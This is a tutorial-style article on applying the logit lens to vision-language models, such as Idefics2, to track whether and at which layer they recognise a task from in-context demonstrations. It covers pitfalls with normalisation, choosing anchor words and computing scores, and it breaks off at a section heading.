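# Using logit-lens readouts to track task recognition in vision-language models during in-context learning

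## How vision-language models pick up a task from examples

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and transcribe scanned pages. Through in-context learning, many can also pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. To do this properly, the model has to work out what task the examples illustrate before applying it to a new image, and its final answer may not show whether it did.

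The logit lens shows that intermediate step by converting a language model's internal state at each layer into probabilities for words. Suppose a prompt shows two memes, one answered "yes" and the other "no", and never mentions hate speech. If the word "hateful" becomes probable halfway through the model, that is some evidence that the model has identified the task. Judging how strong this evidence is requires a rough understanding of how the model works and how the prompt is built.

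### From image to tokens

Most current vision-language models combine a vision encoder, a connecting module and a language model. The encoder splits an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, and the connecting module converts those vectors into a form the language model can accept as input.

Much of the work on this subject uses Idefics2, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues (2024) describe in *What matters when building vision-language models?* how they built it from the vision encoder SigLIP-SO400M and the text-only language model Mistral-7B. A perceiver resampler, which is a small attention network, connects the two and condenses each image from 729 vectors to 64.

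A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector called its embedding. Idefics2 inserts the 64 image vectors into the same sequence, where the image appeared in the prompt. These vectors are then called visual tokens, and the language model processes them alongside the text. Qwen2.5-VL, which is also common in these experiments, works the same way. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes its image vectors as "simply put in the context" like any other embedding.

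Some models take in image information at several depths. OpenFlamingo keeps images out of the token sequence and uses cross-attention, in which extra blocks between the language-model layers let text positions draw on the image vectors. Qwen3-VL keeps images and text in a single sequence, but also adds image features directly inside the first three language-model layers (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*). Image information therefore enters different models at different layers, which is a reason for care when comparing the depth at which two of them seem to recognise a task.

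### Layers, hidden states and the last position

At every token position the language model holds a vector, the hidden state. It starts out as the token's embedding and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector and leaves the earlier contents in the sum. The additions come from attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and from a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. In the notation of Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, the hidden state at the last position $N$ after all $L$ layers is

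$$h_N^L = h_N^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_{N,k}^l + m_N^l\Big)$$

where $h_N^0$ is the embedding, $a_{N,k}^l$ is what attention head $k$ in layer $l$ contributes, and $m_N^l$ is what that layer's feed-forward network contributes.

After the last layer, the model normalises this vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one column of weights for each entry in the vocabulary. The product is a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out these steps in full. The logit lens applies the final step early, say after layer 12, so that a researcher can see which words come out. This is possible because the hidden state is a running sum of fixed size.

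Causal masking lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The visual tokens of the first meme in a prompt therefore carry no information about the answer that follows it or about the second meme. Only the last position can attend to the whole prompt, and the model's answer begins there, so researchers usually take readings at that position.

### A prompt with two memes

*TACO* (Li, Yun and colleagues, 2025), a paper about choosing good examples for such prompts, uses a layout that will recur. The prompt opens with an instruction to study some image-text pairs, think about what the target task is, and then answer a question about a new image. The demonstrations follow, each a triplet $(I, Q, R)$ of an image, a task-specific text, and the correct response. The final part is the query, which has a new image and its text, with the response left blank.

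For example, a two-demonstration prompt from HatefulMemes, a dataset for detecting hate speech in memes, starts with a meme, followed by "Query:" with the meme's caption and a request to classify it, then "Response:" and the answer "yes". A second meme follows in the same format with the answer "no". The third meme also has a caption and a request, but the prompt ends after "Response:". In Idefics2, the three images take up 192 token positions at the standard setting.

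The standard wording does not define "yes." Li and colleagues made a separate, easier version by adding the question "Is it hateful?" to the demonstrations. Without that question, two memes fit many possible rules. "Yes" could mark the hateful one, the funny one, or the one with a person in it. The examples narrow the choice a little, but the model must also rely on what is familiar from its training.

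### Recognising a task and learning one

That reliance on familiar tasks is half of a distinction which comes from work on text. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two things that demonstrations might do for a model. In task recognition, the demonstrations merely indicate which known task to perform, and the model then performs it as it would have anyway. In task learning, the model takes a new rule from the way the demonstrations pair inputs with labels. Formally, a model confined to recognition satisfies

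$$p(y \mid x, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

where $x$ is the new input, $y$ its predicted label, and $x_i, y_i$ the demonstration inputs and labels. The right-hand side has the inputs and the labels but no record of which went with which, so reshuffling the labels among the demonstrations would change nothing.

To measure task recognition separately from learning how inputs pair with labels, Pan and colleagues altered the labels in the examples. In the Gold condition, they kept the correct labels. In the Random condition, they drew each label at random from the task's label set, so a film review might have the wrong sentiment. This left the task recognisable but made the pairing useless. In the Abstract condition, they replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removed any task description from the prompt, so that models could learn only from the pairing.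 They ran all three conditions on 16 text-classification datasets with models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families.

Random performance stayed roughly flat as models grew and demonstrations increased. Even the smallest models scored well above chance. With eight examples, the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model beat the random baseline by about 10 points. Abstract performance started low and rose steeply. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched their Gold scores on label mappings that could not have appeared in their training data. Even small models therefore seem able to recognize a task from a few examples, while learning a new mapping requires a large model and enough examples.

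Task recognition and task learning are harder to separate than the experiment makes it look. Pan and colleagues concede that a large model may handle abstract labels by matching the pattern to a concept it already has, which would be an advanced form of recognition. In the meme prompt, the pairing of memes with answers also helps to identify the task, because the memes and the "yes" and "no" answers, taken separately, don't settle which question is being answered. In research on vision-language models, "task recognition" usually means, more loosely, identifying which task the demonstrations illustrate from any evidence, including the pairing.

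Li (2025), in *Advancing Multimodal In-Context Learning in Large Vision-Language Models with Task-aware Demonstrations*, applied the distinction to images and concluded that recognition matters more than learning in the two models tested. To isolate recognition, Li replaced the questions or the responses in all the demonstrations with those from a single demonstration. The result deserves some caution because, when every response is the same, the prompt no longer shows the set of possible answers, which Pan's random labels preserve.

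Yang and colleagues, working on text models, define recognition still more narrowly, as finding the set of candidate labels. They identified attention heads that push the hidden state towards the directions of those labels in the unembedding matrix, and largely separate heads that then turn it towards the correct label. By this standard, a model has recognised the meme task once it is ready to answer "yes" or "no", even if nothing inside it corresponds to "hateful". Anyone interpreting a logit-lens readout therefore has to distinguish finding the labels from representing the concept they refer to.

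### Task mappings

Li, Yun and colleagues call the rule a task mapping. It is the process inside the model that maps an image and its text to a response. Each demonstration has a local mapping $f_i : (I_i, Q_i) \to R_i$. The model combines these into a global mapping $\hat f$, which it applies to the query.

They call a task specific-mapping if all its demonstrations follow one rule, $f_1 = f_2 = \dots = f_n$, as in HatefulMemes. In generalized-mapping tasks, the rules vary. In one of their prompts, the first question is in what country a scene could be found (Vietnam), the second is whether a vehicle is a buggy or a car (buggy), and the last is what a third image shows. Each answer requires different reasoning, so the task as a whole can be described only as answering questions about pictures.

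The formal definition is less precise than its notation suggests. A single demonstration cannot determine a function, since infinitely many rules map the same meme to "yes". The task's designer therefore has to judge whether two demonstrations "share" a mapping, and the model may be using a different rule that fits both. The distinction between single-rule and varied-rule tasks is still useful when reading a logit lens, because a single-rule task usually has a name that a researcher can look for among the decoded words. When the rules vary, it is much less clear which word to look for.

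### What accuracy leaves open

Several different failures produce the same wrong answer, so counting a model's correct answers is an unreliable way to check whether it picked up the task.

Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, built a task in which each image contains several objects, one of which is the odd one out, and the demonstrations imply whether to judge by colour or by shape. A model that answers "star" when the right answer is "gray" has used the wrong feature, so it failed to recognise the task. If it answers "square" instead of "star", it used the right feature but misread the image. With four demonstrations, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 88.4 percent when the objects were described in text and 63.6 percent when they were shown as images. Both kinds of error occur, and the drop in score alone doesn't show which is responsible.

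Here the two failures produce different answers, because colour words and shape words are different. In the meme task, they can produce the same answer. A model may answer "no" to a hateful meme because it has not inferred what "yes" stands for, or because it has inferred the task but cannot make out the image.

Correct answers are also ambiguous evidence that a model has picked up the task, because a guess on a balanced yes-or-no task succeeds half the time. In *Mimicking or Reasoning*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found vision-language models copying answers from the demonstrations, and they suspect that some models learn little from them beyond the expected answer format. OpenFlamingo's accuracy rose steadily when they added demonstrations from the same dataset as the query, but demonstrations of the same type of task from a different dataset brought little or no gain. They also point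 out that many benchmark questions are well defined without any demonstrations, so answering them correctly is weak evidence of in-context learning.

Researchers disagree about how much vision-language models use the images in their demonstrations. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) studied captioning and found that the models attended mainly to the text. *From Introspection to Best Practices* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that the images' importance depended on the task. Removing or swapping the demonstration images barely hurt performance on several sets of medical questions, but did hurt it when models had to extract information from text-heavy images.

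Newer models appear to learn more from demonstrations. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pictures that contradict what they would expect, such as a peacock with three legs. Models often answer "2" when asked to count the legs. Sixteen demonstrations raised the largest Qwen3-VL model's accuracy by 27.2 points on such pictures and by only 2.9 points on ordinary ones. This suggests that the demonstrations taught more than the answer format, which should have helped about equally on both kinds of picture.

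This experiment also shows that careful behavioural tests can separate some causes of error. If demonstrations correct a mistake, the model could already see the legs, and expectation had overridden the visual evidence. But the method needs specially edited images, and its results are averages. They don't show what happened on a particular prompt or where in the model it happened.

Internal readouts are meant to fill those gaps, and researchers use them to answer two questions. The first is whether the model has recognised the task, meaning that words for the task become probable at the last position when the demonstrations call for them. This can fail even in easy cases. In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) looked inside text models for task words, such as "capital" after a demonstration pairing Germany with Berlin. For one well-known set of film reviews, the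 word "sentiment" hardly appeared. The second question is at what depth the model recognises the task. Layers run in order, so a task that the model identifies only in the late layers cannot have guided how earlier layers processed the query image.

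## Reading word probabilities from each layer

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 using GPT-2, a text-only model from OpenAI. The method needs one ordinary run of the model and a little extra arithmetic, and it works almost unchanged on vision-language models. However, small differences in how researchers apply the method can change which words it produces.

### The computation

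The researcher runs the prompt through the model once and stores the hidden state at the readout position after every layer. Each stored vector then goes through the model's final normalisation, the unembedding matrix and the softmax. For layer $l$,

$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\big)$$

where $h_l$ is the hidden state after that layer and $p_l$ gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Here $W_U$ holds each word's weights in a row. Papers that store them in columns write $W_U^\top$ instead. In pseudocode:

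```
states, output_logits = run_model(prompt)   # one forward pass
pos = index of the last prompt token

for layer in 1 ... L:
    h = states[layer][pos]
    logits[layer] = W_U @ final_norm(h)
    p[layer] = softmax(logits[layer])

check that logits[L] matches output_logits[pos]
```

In a toy example, a model's hidden states have three numbers and its vocabulary has four words. After some middle layer, the hidden state at the last position is (7, 5, 1). RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, divides a vector by the square root of its mean squared entry. Here that is $\sqrt{(49+25+1)/3} = 5$, so the normalised vector is (1.4, 1.0, 0.2). Each word's logit is the dot product of this vector and the word's weights.

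| Word | Weights | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| hateful | (2, 0, 1) | 3.0 | 64% |
| yes | (0, 2, 0) | 2.0 | 24% |
| no | (0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 9% |
| the | (−1, 1, 2) | 0.0 | 3% |

The reading at this layer is "hateful", even if later layers add enough in the "yes" direction for the model to answer "yes". A real vocabulary has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, so researchers usually look at the top few words or track words they chose in advance.

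### Why the middle of a model is readable

Training fits the unembedding matrix to the last layer only, so it is not obvious that it should produce sensible words at layer 12. The explanation lies in the running sum. If $u_k$ is what layer $k$ adds, the model's final logits are

$$z = W_U \cdot \mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} u_k\Big)$$

and the logit lens simply drops the sum over later layers, as *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) sets out. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, describes this as setting the output of every later layer to zero. The reading is therefore the output that the model would give if the remaining layers added nothing.

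The last layer has to output a vector that the unembedding matrix can decode, and earlier layers' contributions stay in that vector unless a later layer cancels them. Earlier layers are therefore likely to write in a compatible form, but this isn't guaranteed. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its hidden state at every layer and still compute the same outputs, and the lens would then produce nonsense. Training makes this less likely because each layer adds to its input, so leaving the vector mostly unchanged is easy to learn. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones.

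In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the earliest layers sometimes decoded to nonsense. The next layers often gave shallow guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech. The guesses then gradually approached the final prediction, often getting close to it well before the last layer. After "model with 175", for instance, one intermediate guess was "million". The input word mostly disappeared from the readings after the first layer. When a sentence repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the model predicted the repeated "plasma" only in the last few layers, so it must have kept the word in some form that the lens did not show.

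Readings from early layers are the least reliable. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that, on one text model, the plain logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, while a corrected lens did better in those layers.

A further doubt is whether the logit lens, which was developed on text models, still works on vision-language models, which are usually built by training a finished language model on images. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025) tested how much this training changes the language model. They gave the same text examples to Idefics2 and to Mistral, the language model it was built from, and compared the hidden states that carried the task. The average cosine similarity was 0.89, against 0.58 for mismatched pairs. The later training had apparently left this part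 of the language model largely intact, which makes it more plausible that the logit lens still works.

### Which position to read

Researchers usually read the last token of the prompt because it can draw on everything before it. Li and colleagues decode the last token of the closing "Response:" at each layer, and Li does the same with Idefics2 for a single two-example prompt. Luo and colleagues use a shorter template, with "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each answer, and read the last delimiter, the colon just before the missing answer.

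Evidence from Idefics2 supports this choice. Luo and colleagues plotted the model's layer 23 hidden states in two dimensions, with similar vectors close together. The states at the last delimiter grouped mostly by task, whether the examples were text or images, although two food-related tasks overlapped. The states at the example inputs did not group by task.

An experiment in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) suggests roughly when image information reaches the last position. They blocked the last position of LLaVA 1.5, an open vision-language model, from attending to the visual tokens that covered an object and their immediate neighbours. This had no effect in layers 1 to 10, but in layers 15 to 24 it cut performance on questions about the object to 82 percent of its normal level. An early reading at the last position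 may therefore lack evidence from the image that the model has already processed at other positions.

Readings from early layers can also reflect the token at the readout position. In Idefics2, the early layers commonly decode to the German word "auf". Luo and colleagues report that this word corresponds to the colon throughout the model, so a researcher who sees it has probably not made a mistake.

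Another candidate is the label of a demonstration, such as the first "yes" in the meme prompt. By that point the model has processed an image, its text and the answer, so the task might appear there before the final "Response:". Luo and colleagues note that text examples placed before a query produce a task vector, a hidden state that carries the task. But a reading at the label is harder to interpret because the model is predicting what comes next, usually a line break or the start of the next example. The first label also follows only one demonstration, which fits more possible rules than two would.

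Visual tokens mostly show what is in the picture. Neo and colleagues decoded the visual tokens of LLaVA 1.5 for 170 photographs containing large objects. In the best layer for each photograph, an average of 23.7 percent of the tokens covering the object decoded to its name. The average for a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-2B, was 6.5 percent.

Some readings at image positions are even worse. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) report in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* that word maps of an image often work poorly on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), late-layer visual tokens decoded to commas, articles and prepositions, and words such as "bench" and "refrigerator" appeared only after a component associated with text in general was removed.

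The word rankings may still contain useful information even when the top word is useless. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, trained a simple classifier on how highly the correct word ranked against alternatives at each layer. The classifier scored 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, at detecting whether Qwen2.5-VL's visual tokens contained evidence for an object and its colour, material or shape.

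Even a clear reading at an image position provides little information about the task, because causal masking prevents image tokens from attending to later text. Veikherman and colleagues put the image before the question, so their readings at image positions depend only on the image. In the meme prompt, the query image follows the demonstrations, so its visual tokens could carry some information about the task, but the query's own text still comes later. Prompts with one image can't show whether visual tokens carry information from earlier demonstrations.

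### Whether to normalise

Many published formulas leave out the normalisation. Neo and colleagues, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, Veikherman and colleagues, and *CircuitProbe* (2025) all write the lens as the hidden state multiplied by the unembedding matrix. Their code may include the normalisation, but anyone who implements the formula as printed will get different numbers. Luo and colleagues include the normalisation in their description and pseudocode.

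*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) writes the two common kinds of normalisation as one expression:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(h) = \frac{g \odot Ph}{\sigma(h)} + b$$

Here $\sigma(h)$ is a single number measuring the size of the vector, and $g$ is a learned gain that rescales each entry separately. In LayerNorm, $P$ subtracts the mean and $b$ is a learned bias. In RMSNorm, $P$ changes nothing and $b$ is zero.

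With RMSNorm, leaving out $\sigma(h)$ multiplies every logit at a layer by the same factor. The words keep the same order, but their probabilities become too sharp or too flat. In the toy example, the logits become 15, 10, 5 and 0, and the probability of "hateful" rises from 64 percent to more than 99 percent. The size of the hidden state usually changes with depth, so the distortion does too. A word's probability could then rise across layers only because the hidden state is getting larger.

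Leaving out the gain can also change how the words rank. If the toy model's gains were 0.5, 2 and 1, the normalised vector would be (0.7, 2.0, 0.2), and "yes" would score 4.0 against 1.6 for "hateful". Veikherman and colleagues rank words instead of comparing their probabilities, which removes the problem with $\sigma(h)$ but not the one caused by omitting the gain.

Gains can vary widely. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports stored normalisation weights from about −1.10 to 81.50 in a version of Gemma-2, Google's open text model. Gemma-2 adds one to each stored weight before using it, so multiplying by the stored values applies the wrong gains. The original logit-lens plots of GPT-2 differ from the formula above because they used normalised vectors without the learned rescaling.

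### The whole hidden state or one component

Decoding the whole hidden state shows what has accumulated at a position. To see what one layer contributed, a researcher can decode just the output of its attention heads or its feed-forward network. *V-SEAM* (2025) did this for LLaVA and InstructBLIP, another open vision-language model. Answer words such as "yes" began to appear in the attention output around layer 9, and words for image content, such as "wood", became more prominent between layers 16 and 25.

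The two readings can differ and both be correct. Suppose that, in the toy model, the attention heads of the latest layer added (0, 4, 0) to reach the hidden state (7, 5, 1). After we divide it by the size of the whole state, 5, this contribution adds 1.6 to the logit for "yes", 0.8 each to "no" and "the", and nothing to "hateful". The top word for the attention output is therefore "yes", while the top word for the whole state is still "hateful".

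Scaling is harder for components because some are very small. *Backward Lens* (2024), which decodes training gradients in GPT-2 instead of hidden states, found that vectors close to zero decode to nearly the same words as a zero vector. Normalising each vector by its own size produced clearer words, but it also makes a negligible contribution look as definite as a large one. Dividing by the size of the whole hidden state, as in the toy example, keeps the contributions comparable.

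The whole hidden state can also be read partway through a layer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reads it before the attention heads and again before the feed-forward network, showing which half of the layer changed the prediction. For task recognition, the whole state is the natural starting point because the first question is whether the task is readable at all, regardless of which component put it there.

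### What kind of model the method needs

*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu et al., 2025) concludes that methods developed for language models can be extended to multimodal models with moderate adjustments. For the logit lens, the adjustments depend mainly on how images enter the model.

A researcher can decode any position in Idefics2, including the visual tokens, but the 64 visual tokens for each image don't correspond neatly to places in the picture. LLaVA 1.5 keeps one visual token for each of 576 patches, so Neo and colleagues could match decoded words to objects.

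OpenFlamingo brings images in through cross-attention, so its sequence has no visual tokens to decode. Researchers can still read the last token as before, but they must decide whether "layer 12" means the state before or after the neighbouring cross-attention block, and use that definition consistently.

The standard lens suits models that normalise a copy of the hidden state before each attention or feed-forward step and leave the hidden state itself unchanged. Some older designs instead normalise the hidden state itself after adding each step's output to it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* adapts the lens for a network of this kind by setting the later layers' outputs to zero while keeping their normalisations.

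Logit-lens readouts require open weights, or the access a model's developer has, because the researcher needs both the hidden states and the unembedding matrix. A commercial interface that returns only text, or text with a few output probabilities, is not enough. Li and colleagues tested their example-selection method on GPT-4V, a closed model from OpenAI, but ran their analysis of task mappings only on OpenFlamingo and Idefics2.

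### Checking the implementation

The last layer's readout must match the model's actual output, as *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) states alongside its formula. A check for this should compare the logits, not just the top word, and allow for small rounding differences.

Passing this test doesn't prove that the other layers are right. For many models, Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library returns the last hidden state already normalised and the earlier ones unnormalised. Code that omits the normalisation therefore passes at the last layer but is wrong at every other layer. Code that normalises every state is wrong only at the last layer, where it normalises twice. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* avoids both errors by normalising a vector only if it has not already come out of a normalisation layer. Another useful check is to capture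 the last layer's raw output and confirm that normalising it once gives the correct logits.

| Fault | Typical symptom |
|---|---|
| No normalisation | Probabilities are too sharp or too flat; there may be a sudden jump at the last layer |
| Normalising twice | Only the last layer disagrees with the model's output |
| Wrong gain | Words appear in the wrong order, and the last layer fails the check |
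| Reading a padding token | Prompts of different lengths give strange or nearly identical readings |
| Reading after the answer has begun | The last layer predicts the answer's continuation |
| Image missing from the input | Swapping the query image changes nothing |
| Counting layers from the wrong place | Every result is one layer too early or too late |
| Applying the softmax twice | Probabilities are nearly equal at every layer |

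Layer counts are easy to get wrong when comparing papers. Neo and colleagues report 33 layers for LLaVA 1.5, while Luo and colleagues report 32, probably because Neo and colleagues also count the embedding, which comes before the first layer.

The double softmax can also occur when a researcher compares only a few words. Luo and colleagues describe taking the softmax of three words' probabilities, but their pseudocode applies it to the three logits, which is the correct way to get relative probabilities. Following the description literally would shrink the differences between the words, so that no word could exceed 58 percent even if the model gave it all the probability.

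## Choosing anchor words and scoring them

At a single token position, a model with 32 layers and 32,000 vocabulary entries gives about a million word probabilities. To reduce these to a few curves, researchers choose anchor words for what the model might have inferred, such as the name of the task or the right answer, and track only those words across layers. The curves therefore depend on the model, the chosen words, and how the researchers combine the probabilities.

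### Two published schemes

Li and colleagues sort their anchor words for HatefulMemes into four categories and call the method the in-context lens.

| Category | Anchor words | What a high reading should mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | category, judge, label, identify, predict | The model has recognised that it must classify something |
| Deep | hateful, offensive, biased, harmful, inappropriate | The model has recognised that it must look for harmful content |
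| Correct | The right answer for this query ("yes" or "no") | The model favours the right answer |
| Wrong | The opposite answer | The model favours the wrong answer |

For each layer, they measure each of the four categories' share of the output, scale the shares to total 100 percent and draw a pie chart. Li had earlier drawn pie charts of Idefics2's readings without defining any word categories.

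The Deep words are ambiguous. "Offensive" may name the task or just describe the query meme. Harmless query memes can separate the two, because Deep words should still gain some probability on them if the model has identified the task.

Luo and colleagues use only three tokens at a time. The first, "Auf", stands for the input, because it is the token the logit lens usually gives for the colon in Idefics2. The second stands for the task and is "capital", "currency", "species", "baby", "color" or "flavor". The third is the correct answer to the query. They repeat each reading with 100 different sets of five examples and average the curves. They also count which token ranked first in each of the 100 runs and show the counts in pie charts, which need no anchor words.

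Using a single word per category makes the scores easy to understand, but it is easy to choose the wrong word. For the task of naming a country's capital from text examples, "capital" was not among the five most probable tokens at layer 18, which were "headquarters", "cities", "city", "cidade" and "centro". With image examples, only "currency" and "species" reached the top five for their own tasks. A low curve for "capital" could therefore mean that the researchers tracked the wrong word, even though the model had recognised the task.

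### Building word sets carefully

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky et al., 2024) offers a good example of how to choose words. It tests whether Llama-2, a text model trained mostly on English, passes through English internally when it translates between other languages, such as from French to Chinese. The test requires assigning decoded tokens to languages, which is difficult because a token like "an" is common in English, French and German.

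They avoided the problem by using prompts with one obvious next word and building a closed set of words for each language. They searched Llama-2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words with a single-token English translation. For German, French and Russian, they translated these words and discarded any that shared a first token with the English version. For example, they discarded "photographier" because it starts with "photo", as "photograph" does. This left 139 Chinese, 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words for their word-repetition task.

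Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, added synonyms from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, so that "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce" all counted as French for "shop". They also required that no two word sets share a token. The same rule makes sense for task recognition, because a token shared by Shallow and Deep can't help tell them apart.

Wendler and colleagues plotted the raw probabilities of the English and Chinese words, along with entropy, which measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the vocabulary. In the first half of the layers, neither word had noticeable probability, and the entropy was about 14 bits out of a possible 15, close to a uniform spread. Rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 100 percent could have made one language appear to dominate layers where both were negligible.

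### Share, total and log-odds

Most scoring schemes start by adding up the probabilities of a category's tokens:

$$P_l(C) = \sum_{t \in T_C} p_l(t)$$

Here $T_C$ is the set of tokens in category $C$, and $p_l(t)$ is the probability that the logit lens gives token $t$ at layer $l$. The total anchor probability $A_l$ adds up all the categories, and the category share $s_l(C)$ is one category's part of that total:

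$$A_l = \sum_{C'} P_l(C') \qquad\qquad s_l(C) = \frac{P_l(C)}{A_l}$$

The log-odds compare two categories directly:

$$\log \frac{P_l(C_1)}{P_l(C_2)}$$

If each category has one token, the log-odds between two categories equal the difference between their logits. Unlike shares, log-odds don't change when a researcher adds another category.

Shares and log-odds don't show the total probability of the anchor words. For example, Deep could have a 70 percent share at two layers, even if the anchor words together have 0.1 percent of the model's probability at one layer and 40 percent at the other.

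| Category | Share at both layers | Probability when the total is 0.1% | Probability when the total is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 70% | 0.070% | 28.0% |
| Shallow | 10% | 0.010% | 4.0% |
| Correct | 12% | 0.012% | 4.8% |
| Wrong | 8% | 0.008% | 3.2% |

The two pie charts would look identical, and the log-odds of Deep against Shallow are about 1.95 in both cases. But at the first layer, 99.9 percent of the probability is on untracked words.

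*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) plots the probability a word would have if the model spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary, which gives a baseline for judging small probabilities. With 32,000 tokens, that is about 0.003 percent each. If each of the 12 anchor words in the example is one token, their even share is 0.0375 percent together. Their actual total of 0.1 percent is less than three times that. The Deep words have about 4.5 times their even share, which could be a faint trace of the task if it recurs over many prompts, but is still far too low to suggest that the model is about to output "hateful".

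A cut-off is a cruder safeguard. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) sums probabilities over synonyms in 13 languages and applies a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches. Applying that threshold to the category totals above would remove everything at the first layer and leave only Deep at the second. It would also hide a category's gradual rise from 1 to 9 percent.

### How the arithmetic changes the picture

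The mismatch between Luo and colleagues' description and their pseudocode makes a large difference to the curves. Suppose that the input, task and answer tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.05 and 0.001:

| Token | Probability | Softmax of probabilities | Softmax of logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.6 | 47% | 92% |
| Task | 0.05 | 27% | 8% |
| Answer | 0.001 | 26% | 0% |

The version with logits equals the category share when each category has one token. For example, the input token's share is 0.6 divided by 0.651, or 92 percent. The version with probabilities never gives a token less than about 21 percent, so an answer with almost no probability still looks like a serious candidate. A published curve that falls below 21 percent must come from a different calculation.

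Li and colleagues leave a different ambiguity. They report the "relative probability of outputs falling into each category" but don't say whether they add up word probabilities or count which category the top word belongs to. Suppose that "yes" has a probability of 30 percent on every prompt and the five Deep words have 8 percent each. Adding the probabilities gives Deep a 57 percent share and "yes" 43 percent. Counting top words gives "yes" 100 percent, because no single Deep word is more probable. Anyone reproducing the pie charts would need to know which method Li and colleagues used.

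The method of averaging over prompts can matter just as much. Suppose that on one prompt the anchor words have half of the total probability and Deep has a 10 percent share of that, while on another they have 0.1 percent and Deep has a 90 percent share. The average of the two shares is 50 percent, but adding up the probabilities before computing the share gives about 10 percent. Luo and colleagues' pseudocode computes the shares for each run separately, so a run in which all three tokens have negligible probability counts as much as one in which they dominate.

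### Pieces of words, spaces and capitals

Some of the tokens in Luo and colleagues' readings are fragments of words, such as "mamm", "flav" and "administr". If a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits "hateful" into "hate" and "ful", the vocabulary has no entry for the whole word. Code that picks one piece automatically may track "ful". The resulting curve typically stays near zero, even on prompts where the model goes on to write "hateful".

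Wendler and colleagues solve this by counting every token that could begin the word. For "flower", these include "f", "fl" and "flow", each with and without a leading space. That works for their carefully filtered word pairs but would badly distort the scores for Li and colleagues' lists. "Offensive" begins with "of" and "inappropriate" begins with "in", so these two very common words would count as signs of deep task recognition. The token "i" would count as both Shallow, for "identify", and Deep, for "inappropriate".

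Wu and colleagues use a stricter rule. They generally choose words that a single token can identify, and use the first token of a longer expression only if it clearly points to one interpretation in context. By this rule, "hate" could stand for "hateful", but "in" is too general to stand for "inappropriate", so the researcher would need a different word.

Many vocabularies also store a leading space as part of the token, so "hateful" in the middle of a sentence and "hateful" at the start of a line are separate entries. A curve may then collapse when someone adds or removes a space at the end of the prompt. Capital letters cause the same problem. For Luo and colleagues' currency task, the top five tokens from text examples include "Currency" once and "currency" twice, probably with and without a leading space. Adding up the scores for all these forms fixes the problem, as long as the researcher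 counts each token only once.

*Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that the usual method of multiplying the probabilities of a word's tokens can give word probabilities that sum to more than 1. The probability of the token "hate" includes cases where the next token is "ful", so adding the probability of "hateful" counts those cases twice. "Hate" and "hateful" can therefore share a category but shouldn't be in competing categories.

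### Synonyms and other languages

Different words for the same thing compete for probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC". If a model divides its probability between them, either word may score lower than a worse answer that has only one common name. In a logit-lens reading, this appears as a weak curve for the anchor word while its synonyms fill the top ranks, as happened with "capital".

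Adding synonyms helps, including those in other languages. For example, "cidade", which appeared among the readings for capitals, is Portuguese for "city". But automatic expansion can add unwanted words. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) tried to add synonyms from BabelNet and found that "acid" brought in many street names for LSD. Filtering by BabelNet's quality tags did not solve the problem, and the lists across 11 languages were so long that few pairs of concepts had no words in common. The researchers dropped the expansion and inspected the model's outputs by hand. For a task with five or ten anchor words, checking every synonym by hand takes a few minutes.

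### List sizes and frequent words

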